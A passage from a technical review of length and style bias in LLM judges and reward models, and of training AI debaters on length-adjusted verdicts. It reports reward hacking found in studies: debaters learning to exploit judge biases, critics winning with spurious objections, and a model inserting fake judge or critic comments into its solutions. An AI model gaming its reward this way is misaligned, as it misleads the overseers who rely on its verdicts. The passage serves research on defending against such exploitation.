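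In the Neighbor set, the longer answer is correct in only 13% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would give the right answer about 87% of the time. The regression was fitted to gold labels and may have learned little more than this rule, which makes its gain on this set less impressive. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows that the judge's preference for longer answers was misleading on these pairs, but it doesn't validate a correction fitted without labels.

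The corrections on SummEval and Nectar did not use gold labels and assumed that length and quality were unrelated. That assumption was wrong, because longer summaries and answers tended to have better labels. A regression fitted to labels could have given length some positive weight, so the results differ from those on LLMBar because of the method as well as the data.

Nectar's result is also hard to interpret because its labels come from GPT-4, which tends to reward detail. The correction may have caused some of the fall from 0.58 to 0.52 just by removing a preference that GPT-4 shares. SummEval's loss is more convincing because its labels are human quality scores, though people can also be biased towards length.

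### Test sets that favour one length

An adjustment can look good on a test set simply because the correct answers tend to be short. Chen and colleagues found an example in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. To control for length, its makers required the correct response to be no longer than the incorrect one. This overcorrected, and the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of pairs.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) creates a similar imbalance on purpose. It uses GPT-4o to lengthen the wrong answer in each pair by about 50%, without adding facts or arguments, and leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is a reasonable way to test whether padding fools a judge, but it would be a poor way to set the size of a length penalty. The longer answer would usually be wrong, so even a penalty that was far too large would score well.

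A fairer test pads the correct side in half the pairs and the wrong side in the rest. An analyst should also report how often a simple rule, such as choosing the shorter argument, gets the right answer on the same debates. If the adjusted judge does no better than the rule, its accuracy is no evidence that it weighed the arguments.

### The trusted-anchor gate

The same kind of correction can help on one dataset and do harm on another, so Xu and colleagues propose a test, called a trusted-anchor gate, for deciding when to use it. An anchor is a comparison with a trusted label from a person or a strong model. The gate turns the correction on for a particular judge, feature and kind of task only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

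To estimate how often the gate makes mistakes, the researchers drew 100 random sets of anchors for each of 60 pools of texts. The correction should be on for pools where verbosity was unrelated to quality and off for those where it was a real sign of quality.

| Anchors | Turned on when it should be | Turned on by mistake, out of 6,000 decisions | Upper limit on the share of pools with a mistake | Best texts recovered where correction helps |
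|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 11.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 6.0% | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 6.0% | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 6.0% | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 6.0% | 74% |

The gate did not turn on a harmful correction in any of 6,000 decisions. But those decisions covered only 60 pools, and decisions about the same pool aren't independent, so the result is still consistent with mistakes in up to 6% of pools.

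The gate is much worse at turning on a helpful correction. Where correction helps, leaving it off recovers 61% of the best texts and always using it recovers 85%. A gate with 40 anchors recovers 76%, a little under two thirds of the possible gain. With five anchors, the gate turns the helpful correction on only 22% of the time. Two rankings should often tie on so few labels, so the tested gate probably required a clear improvement, which is a stricter rule than the paper states.

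Forty anchors labelled by a strong model cost about $0.14, ten times as much as having the cheap judge compare one pool of 30 texts. Reusing those anchors across 100 similar pools adds about 10% to the cost of judging them, but this assumes that verbosity is related to quality in the same way in every pool. If the strong model shares the cheap judge's bias toward elaborate texts, its labels would tend to keep the correction off when it should be on.

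### Manipulated debates with human judges

Gold labels can show whether an adjustment improves accuracy, but not whether presentation misled the judge. Testing that requires changing the presentation, as Liu and colleagues did in debates judged by people.

In each of their detective debates, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both sides set out the facts, then made their arguments, then gave rebuttals. Each of the four stories had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, which makes 68 in total. The 16 came from four manipulations, each applied to either side in two versions:

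- Anchoring presents an early fact as the point of reference for everything that follows.
- Fallacies replace sound reasoning with errors such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer by adding another supporting reason.

Only the manipulated side's arguments and rebuttals changed. Each participant read one debate, chose the side they believed, and earned a small bonus if they were right. The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 participants, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, leaving 369.

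| Manipulated side | People | Share choosing side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A's share was 17.2 percentage points higher when A was the manipulated side than when B was. Half of that difference, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), is the average shift towards the manipulated side. However, side A did slightly worse with a manipulated argument than it did in ordinary debates. That may be chance, since only 72 people read an ordinary debate.

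No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect:

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Between 72 and 76 people judged each type, too few to detect effects of this size reliably. The four estimates are also too close together to rank.

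The 8.6-point figure probably overstates what jargon or extra words would do in an ordinary debate, because the researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. That selection is a reasonable stand-in for a debater that tries out its arguments on a model first.

The other limit is that verbosity and fallacies changed the content as well as the presentation. Jargon comes closest to changing only the presentation, and its effect could be zero.

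People were not good at noticing the manipulations. They reported some bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be less willing to call an argument biased once they have accepted it.

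People were right about 51% of the time with or without the manipulations, because each manipulation helped the culprit's accuser as often as the innocent suspect's accuser. An adjustment that removed the whole 8.6-point shift would therefore hardly raise accuracy in this experiment, and a test with gold labels alone would not show that the shift was gone. In real debates, the adjustment could matter a great deal if the side with the weaker case used such tactics more.

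### Why rewrites need their own control

In paired rendering, the rewriter may also correct spelling or make other unwanted changes. Reber and colleagues use double rewriting to try to cancel out these changes. For length, the rewriter shortens a long argument and then lengthens the shortened version, or does the reverse with a short argument. The estimated effect of length is the difference in score between the two rewrites.

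Averaging separately over arguments that began long and arguments that began short gives two estimates, which can differ. A judge's score might fall only slightly when a long argument is shortened but rise more when a short one is lengthened. Since a length adjustment lowers the score of whichever side wrote more, the estimate for arguments that began long is more relevant.

Reber and colleagues also suggest a way to detect unwanted changes. After two rewrites the argument is back to its original length, so its score should match the original's. A consistent difference means the rewriter has changed something besides length.

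The researchers tested the method on a classifier that measures how positive a film review sounds, where the true effect of length was almost certainly zero. They repeatedly selected 9,374 reviews, choosing them so that the long ones were increasingly positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews gave very different estimates as the selection changed. Comparing each original with a single rewrite gave an increasingly negative effect, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. An analyst could run the same check on debates by selecting them so that the correct side is increasingly often the longer one. If the estimated effect of length changes with the selection, it includes some of the effect of being right.

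Double rewriting can also test an existing correction. The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to fix several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. By this measure, the new model reduced length bias less than a simple comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

Any experiment that adds text also needs a control. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave model reviewers a packet of background facts and found that irrelevant facts disturbed one model family's scores as strongly as relevant ones did. They concluded that the packet's format mattered more than its content and that, without such controls, they would have overstated three of their effects.

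### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that always answers 50% is useless, but it would pass a rewrite test because its verdicts never change with length. An adjustment that pushed every verdict to 50% would pass for the same reason. Chen and colleagues therefore require a judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that preserves what matters and to change after a small edit that alters the correct answer.

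One study tested seven AI judges on scientific claims that might go further than the evidence. People, not models, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges set to be about equally stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain, for example by removing a hedge. Anyone testing an adjustment for confident wording should therefore count the removal of a necessary hedge as a change of substance.

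Length adjustment can fail this kind of test by raising a side's log-odds when it loses a good argument. Suppose both sides write 300 words, and an experimenter deletes a sound 60-word reply from A's argument. The judge then lowers A's log-odds by 0.10. The relative difference in length is now −60/540, or −0.11, so with a g of 1.2 the adjustment adds back 0.13. Deleting the reply has therefore raised A's adjusted log-odds by 0.03. An adjustment that often has this effect is subtracting too much for length, however well it corrects for padding.

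### A test with 400 debates

Suppose an analyst has 400 debates with known answers, none of which helped to fit the adjustment. If the judge is right about 75% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.022

or about 2 percentage points. Comparing adjusted verdicts on one set of 400 with unadjusted verdicts on another would be too imprecise to detect a gain of a few points. It is better to apply both methods to the same debates, because then only the verdicts that flip can affect the difference.

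If the adjustment flips 40 of 400 verdicts, 26 from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). The 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly zero to 6 points. This result is encouraging but inconclusive. A split of 27 to 13 would have lowered p to 0.04, so the usual threshold of 0.05 shouldn't decide the matter alone.

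If 65% of flips are improvements, the analyst needs about 85 flips for an 80% chance of a significant result. If one verdict in ten flips, that takes about 850 debates. Only the debates with flipped verdicts need labels, because the two methods agree on the rest. An analyst who has to pay experts for the correct answers can therefore run the judge on 850 unlabelled debates and have the experts settle only the 85 or so that flipped. This measures the gain in accuracy but not the judge's overall accuracy.

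A small gate is much less dependable here than it was for ranking texts. Forty labelled debates would produce about four flips, and an adjustment passes if it has more good flips than bad ones. With exactly four flips, an adjustment whose flips are right 65% of the time would pass only 56% of the time. One whose flips are right 35% of the time would pass 13% of the time.

Rewrites can give more precise evidence about the length effect, and they need no gold labels. For example, each side might write 150 words in each of 100 debates. A rewriter then produces two versions of A's argument, one expanded to 225 words with no new claims and a control that stays at 150 words. The judge compares the original and both rewrites with the same opposing argument. The figures below are invented.

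| Version of A's argument | Change in A's log-odds from the original | Amount the adjustment subtracts | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten at 150 words | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Expanded to 225 words | +0.50 | 0.24 | +0.26 |

The relative difference in length is 75/375, or 0.2, so a g of 1.2 gives the adjustment of 0.24. Without the control, the adjustment would seem to miss 0.26 of a length effect of 0.50. But rewriting alone accounts for 0.15, so the real length effect is 0.35 and the adjustment misses 0.11 of it. If the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across debates, its standard error over 100 debates is 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.11 from zero.

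From these results, the analyst would know that the adjustment removes about two thirds of this judge's response to padding and probably makes its verdicts more accurate. A larger g would remove more, but the analyst should check it on new labelled debates and on deleted replies before using it.

These findings apply to one version of one judge. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. When Mistral Small went from version 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores became identical and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang recommend checking each new version on about 200 calls before relying on it. An analyst who updates the judge should also repeat the tests on both the labelled debates and the rewrites, since the old coefficient may not fit the new model.

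## Adjusted verdicts as a training reward for debaters

A style coefficient can go out of date even if the judge stays the same, because the arguments can change. They change quickly when developers use verdicts for training. In self-play, two copies of a model debate each other, the judge's verdict is their reward, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely in later debates. If the judge favours long arguments, the debaters learn to write long ones.

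Rewarding debaters with the adjusted verdict is a natural remedy, but no published study appears to have tried it with an estimated style coefficient. The available evidence comes from chatbots trained with length corrections and from debaters trained with other length controls or none.

### A reward that stays zero-sum

Let L be the judge's log-odds for debater A, averaged over both orders. With the style coefficient g and the relative difference in length z, the adjusted reward is

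reward for A = L − g·z

For debater B, both L and z change sign, so

reward for B = −L + g·z = −(reward for A)

The two rewards add to zero, so one debater still gains exactly what the other loses. In the earlier debate between a 300-word and a 100-word argument, L was 0.8, g was 1.2 and z was 0.5. The adjustment lowers A's reward from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises B's from −0.8 to −0.2.

Log-odds may not be the best scale for the final reward. Arnesen and colleagues compared several unadjusted rewards, and debaters trained on the judge's log-odds won 42% of their debates against debaters trained on its probability. This is possibly because log-odds put a lot of weight on verdicts that are already nearly certain. Raising the judge's confidence from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the length term in log-odds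 and then converting the result back to a probability, which makes A's reward in the example 55% and B's 45%. The two rewards always add up to 100%, so the debaters have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game.

The judge also has to show how strongly it favors one side, not just pick a winner. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge for eight independent votes and use the share of votes as the reward. If all eight go to A, A's log-odds are infinite and no correction for length can change them. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the log-odds finite, so a vote of 8 to 0 becomes 8.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 2.83.

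A length adjustment gives weak objections an advantage, so training debaters on adjusted verdicts gives them an incentive to raise such objections. Applying the length penalty only to the debater who wrote the extra words would stop the other debater from benefiting directly, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

### Training against an imperfect correction

A small error in the length correction slightly misstates some scores on a leaderboard, but in training, debaters will tend to learn to exploit it because doing so increases their reward.

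Suppose that, for fixed content, an argument's length adds 0.8·ln(words/100) to the log-odds that the judge favors it. The analyst doesn't know this and subtracts 0.004 for every word above 100. The last column shows what an argument gains over a 100-word argument of equal merit.

| Words | Judge's response to length | Correction | Unearned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
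| 200 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 1.11 | 1.20 | −0.09 |

An extra word adds 0.8 divided by the current word count to the judge's log-odds, and the length adjustment subtracts 0.004. At 100 words the gain is 0.008, so writing more increases the reward. The gain equals the deduction at 200 words, the length that maximizes the reward. The unearned reward there is 0.15, which gives the debater a 54% chance of winning an otherwise even debate.

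The correction still mostly works. Without it, reward would keep rising with length, and there would be no best length. Once both debaters write 200 words, neither has an advantage from length. The remaining problem is that each argument may contain 100 words of padding, which the judge has to read.

A correction that is too strong can instead teach a debater to leave out sound reasons. With a correction of 0.01 per word, the best length is 80 words, and a 200-word argument scores 0.45 less than a 100-word argument of equal merit. Suppose a debater could use the extra 100 words for two sound reasons that add 0.3 to its log-odds on merit. Including them would lower its reward by 0.15. The correction could easily be too strong if longer arguments were also better in the debates used to estimate the coefficient.

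Even a correct curve would adjust only for length. The coefficient also measures the average effect of extra words in earlier debates, where those words may have mostly given new reasons. If training leads debaters to add repetition or confident filler instead, the effect may differ even though the judge hasn't changed.

### Length corrections in chatbot training

Training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset and 8% longer in a summary dataset, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A length coefficient estimated on the original answers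 would have had to hold at lengths far outside their range.

Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount α per token from the reward. In DPO, this adds α times the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers to the log-odds that the model is trained to fit. The model then learns less from a pair when the preferred answer is longer and more when it is shorter. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained this way had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries at the same average length.

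Part of that gain comes from comparing models whose answers were of similar length. The ordinary models' answers stayed short because training held the models close to their starting point, while the models trained with a length penalty could change more. When the researchers compared models with the same freedom to change, the penalty shortened the answers without significantly affecting win rates. That is still a good result, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

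*ODIN* (2024) instead changes the reward model, giving it one output for length and another for content quality so that training can use the quality score alone. This improved the trade-off between score and verbosity with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes DPO and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

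*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. It uses a smooth curve to estimate the average score for answers of each length, then subtracts that average from each answer's score. This assumes that longer answers are no better on average. The method improved results on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, but some of that gain may come from the benchmark favouring shorter answers. The paper also used the corrected scores to label training pairs for chatbots, which improved the chatbot's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for four combinations of chatbot and reward model.

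*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that controlling length need not reduce quality. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. With this method, answers grew early in training and then shrank, so they may have gained useful content before losing the padding.

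But corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then repeated the test with the correct answers expanded from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was long.

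### When the pressure moves to another feature

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, provide the most direct evidence on what happens when training penalises length alone. They trained a small Llama chatbot with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs that had no penalty with those that had the 8-point penalty.

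| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. The penalty didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only that test and the answer lengths would have missed the damage.

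A length penalty likely makes a model sound more confident by encouraging it to drop hedges, which take up words. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. In *One Bias After Another*, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. A length-adjusted reward would also encourage a debater to drop hedges, and the judge could lose useful warnings about weak evidence.

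The researchers in the chatbot experiment chose their penalties rather than estimating them, so a milder correction might do less harm. However, Lamparth and colleagues also retested the scores from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which use an estimated correction. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest corrected score. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction seemed to have worked.

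The correction often failed among answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval's instructions, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the length bias was stronger than before, whichever direction it had originally run. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before the correction. Debate training usually compares several speeches on the same question, so if a correction works only on average across questions, the debater can still learn to write too much or too little.

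Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias to another feature or overcorrected. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every text, because the outcome depends on what the model writes after training, and the fixed set doesn't contain those texts. Of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed, none came with enough evidence to rule out both failures. For debates, the proof means an adjustment can pass every test on existing arguments and still be a bad reward.

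### How researchers have trained debaters

Early attempts to train debaters had little success. In a project described in a 2023 progress update, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude for single-speech debates and, according to Arnesen and colleagues, found no significant gain in judge accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues obtained the four-point gain in judge accuracy with a form of DPO. At each turn, one debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and scored the speech by the judge's average confidence at the end of those debates. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model they had trained on human verdicts, so its stated confidence was better calibrated. Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%.

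The prompts told debaters to be concise, but the reward had no term for length. Such an instruction is a weak safeguard if the reward favours the opposite behaviour. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but rewarded it for making the judge reject the solution. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end.

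The study by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to training on a style-adjusted reward. They trained one Gemini model to write both solutions to mathematics problems and critiques of those solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The critic received a penalty for exceeding its word limit, but the researchers chose the penalty instead of estimating it from verdicts, and it had no effect below the limit. They compared this setup with a version without a critic, where the judge read only the solution.

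Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth throughout training, and solution accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the correct answer was used as the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain of two points because a developer without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

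When trained without a critic, the model began to insert comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. A style regression would have missed this behavior, because an analyst would be unlikely to think of adding a feature for these comments before seeing them.

Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Debaters may therefore be especially likely to learn to exploit any style bias that remains after adjustment, because the same trick can earn reward in every debate.

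Adding a critic doesn't reliably prevent this. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a Qwen model in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A style correction also can't give the judge knowledge that neither debater supplies. Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels, without training on them, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

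### Safeguards during training

Debaters will exploit whatever a correction misses, so a developer needs ways to notice when the correction fails and to update it. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Safeguard | What it contributes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating the coefficient | Follows changes in how debaters write | A wrong correction that appears to be right |
| Randomised rewrites | Separate the effect of length from that of content | Mistakes by the rewriter, and features it leaves unchanged |
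| Word caps | Stop debaters from competing on length | Emphasis, bluffing and other tactics that take few words |
| Held-out judges | Reveal tricks that work on only one judge | Biases that the judges share |
| Gold-label audits | Measure accuracy directly | Problems on questions without known answers |

Re-estimating the coefficient can fail to correct drift, as the earlier example shows. With a penalty of 0.004 per word, debaters settle at 200 words, where the judge's response rises by 0.8/200 = 0.004 per word, so a straight line fitted to the new arguments gives 0.004 again. With the excessive penalty of 0.01, they settle at 80 words, where the response rises by 0.8/80 = 0.01 per word. In both cases the new estimate matches the old one, because debaters move to the length at which the penalty per word equals the rise in the judge's response per word.

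The analyst needs arguments of many different lengths to fit the whole length curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes one way to fit it, alternating between refitting the curve and training the reward model further with the fitted length effect removed. But trained debaters may all write about the same amount, which leaves little variation to fit. They may also write less when their case is weak, and refitting would then repeat the mistake behind the truncation attack on AlpacaEval.

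To supply the missing variation, a separate model can expand or condense each speech in a sample of debates to a length chosen at random before the judge reads it. These debates show how the judge responds to the current debaters' writing at every length. A developer could also rewrite every speech in all debates, so that a debater's own choice of length would hardly affect its reward. That would need an extra model call for each speech, and debaters might learn to write speeches that become more persuasive when rewritten.

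A word cap takes less work and limits the damage from a bad coefficient. With a 150-word cap, the leftover reward in the example is at most 0.12, and it cancels out once both debaters write 150 words. Because caps also cut useful explanations, Kenton and colleagues consider less restrictive controls an important goal for future work.

Held-out judges take no part in training and read only a sample of the debates. Arnesen and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o as one. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, who argued without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the judge they trained with. The debaters' result is encouraging, but both judges were GPT-4 models. If both favour long arguments, a debater that learns to write more will win more often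 with both. Carro and colleagues mention diverse juries as a possible defence against a judge's systematic errors, but this would help only if the jurors' biases differed.

Only gold labels can show directly whether training is making verdicts more accurate. The developer keeps a set of questions with known answers out of training and has each new version of the debater argue them. If the reward rises while accuracy on these questions falls, the debaters are exploiting the judge, and the developer can return to an earlier version. This audit should also record the length, stated confidence, hedging and formatting of the new arguments, because otherwise it may show that something has gone wrong without showing what.

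Labelled questions may be easier to judge than the open questions for which developers want debate. Mathematics, for example, has definite answers, and a judge can check some of the steps. A persuasive but wrong argument about policy or research strategy may be much harder to recognise, so a good audit result on mathematics gives only limited reassurance about open questions.

A developer can look for some of these problems before training begins. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and selected those that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. The critic's benefit on those problems remained when the researchers compared it with giving the solver a similar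 number of extra reasoning tokens, so the additional text alone didn't explain it.

The same test would also work for an adjusted reward. A debater writes 20 speeches for the same side of a question, and the developer compares the speech with the highest adjusted reward to the average of the other 19. If the selected speeches are consistently longer but contain no more reasons, the length correction is too weak. If they are shorter and leave out sound replies, the correction is too strong. If they contain fewer hedges or more bold type, selection now favors those features instead of length.

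The study by Arcadia Alignment covered only 28 questions in its main experiments. Selecting from existing answers is also a milder test than training, because it can find only what the model already writes occasionally, while training can gradually develop tactics that the original model almost never uses. A correction that fails this test is unlikely to be safe as a reward, but one that passes still needs audits throughout training.
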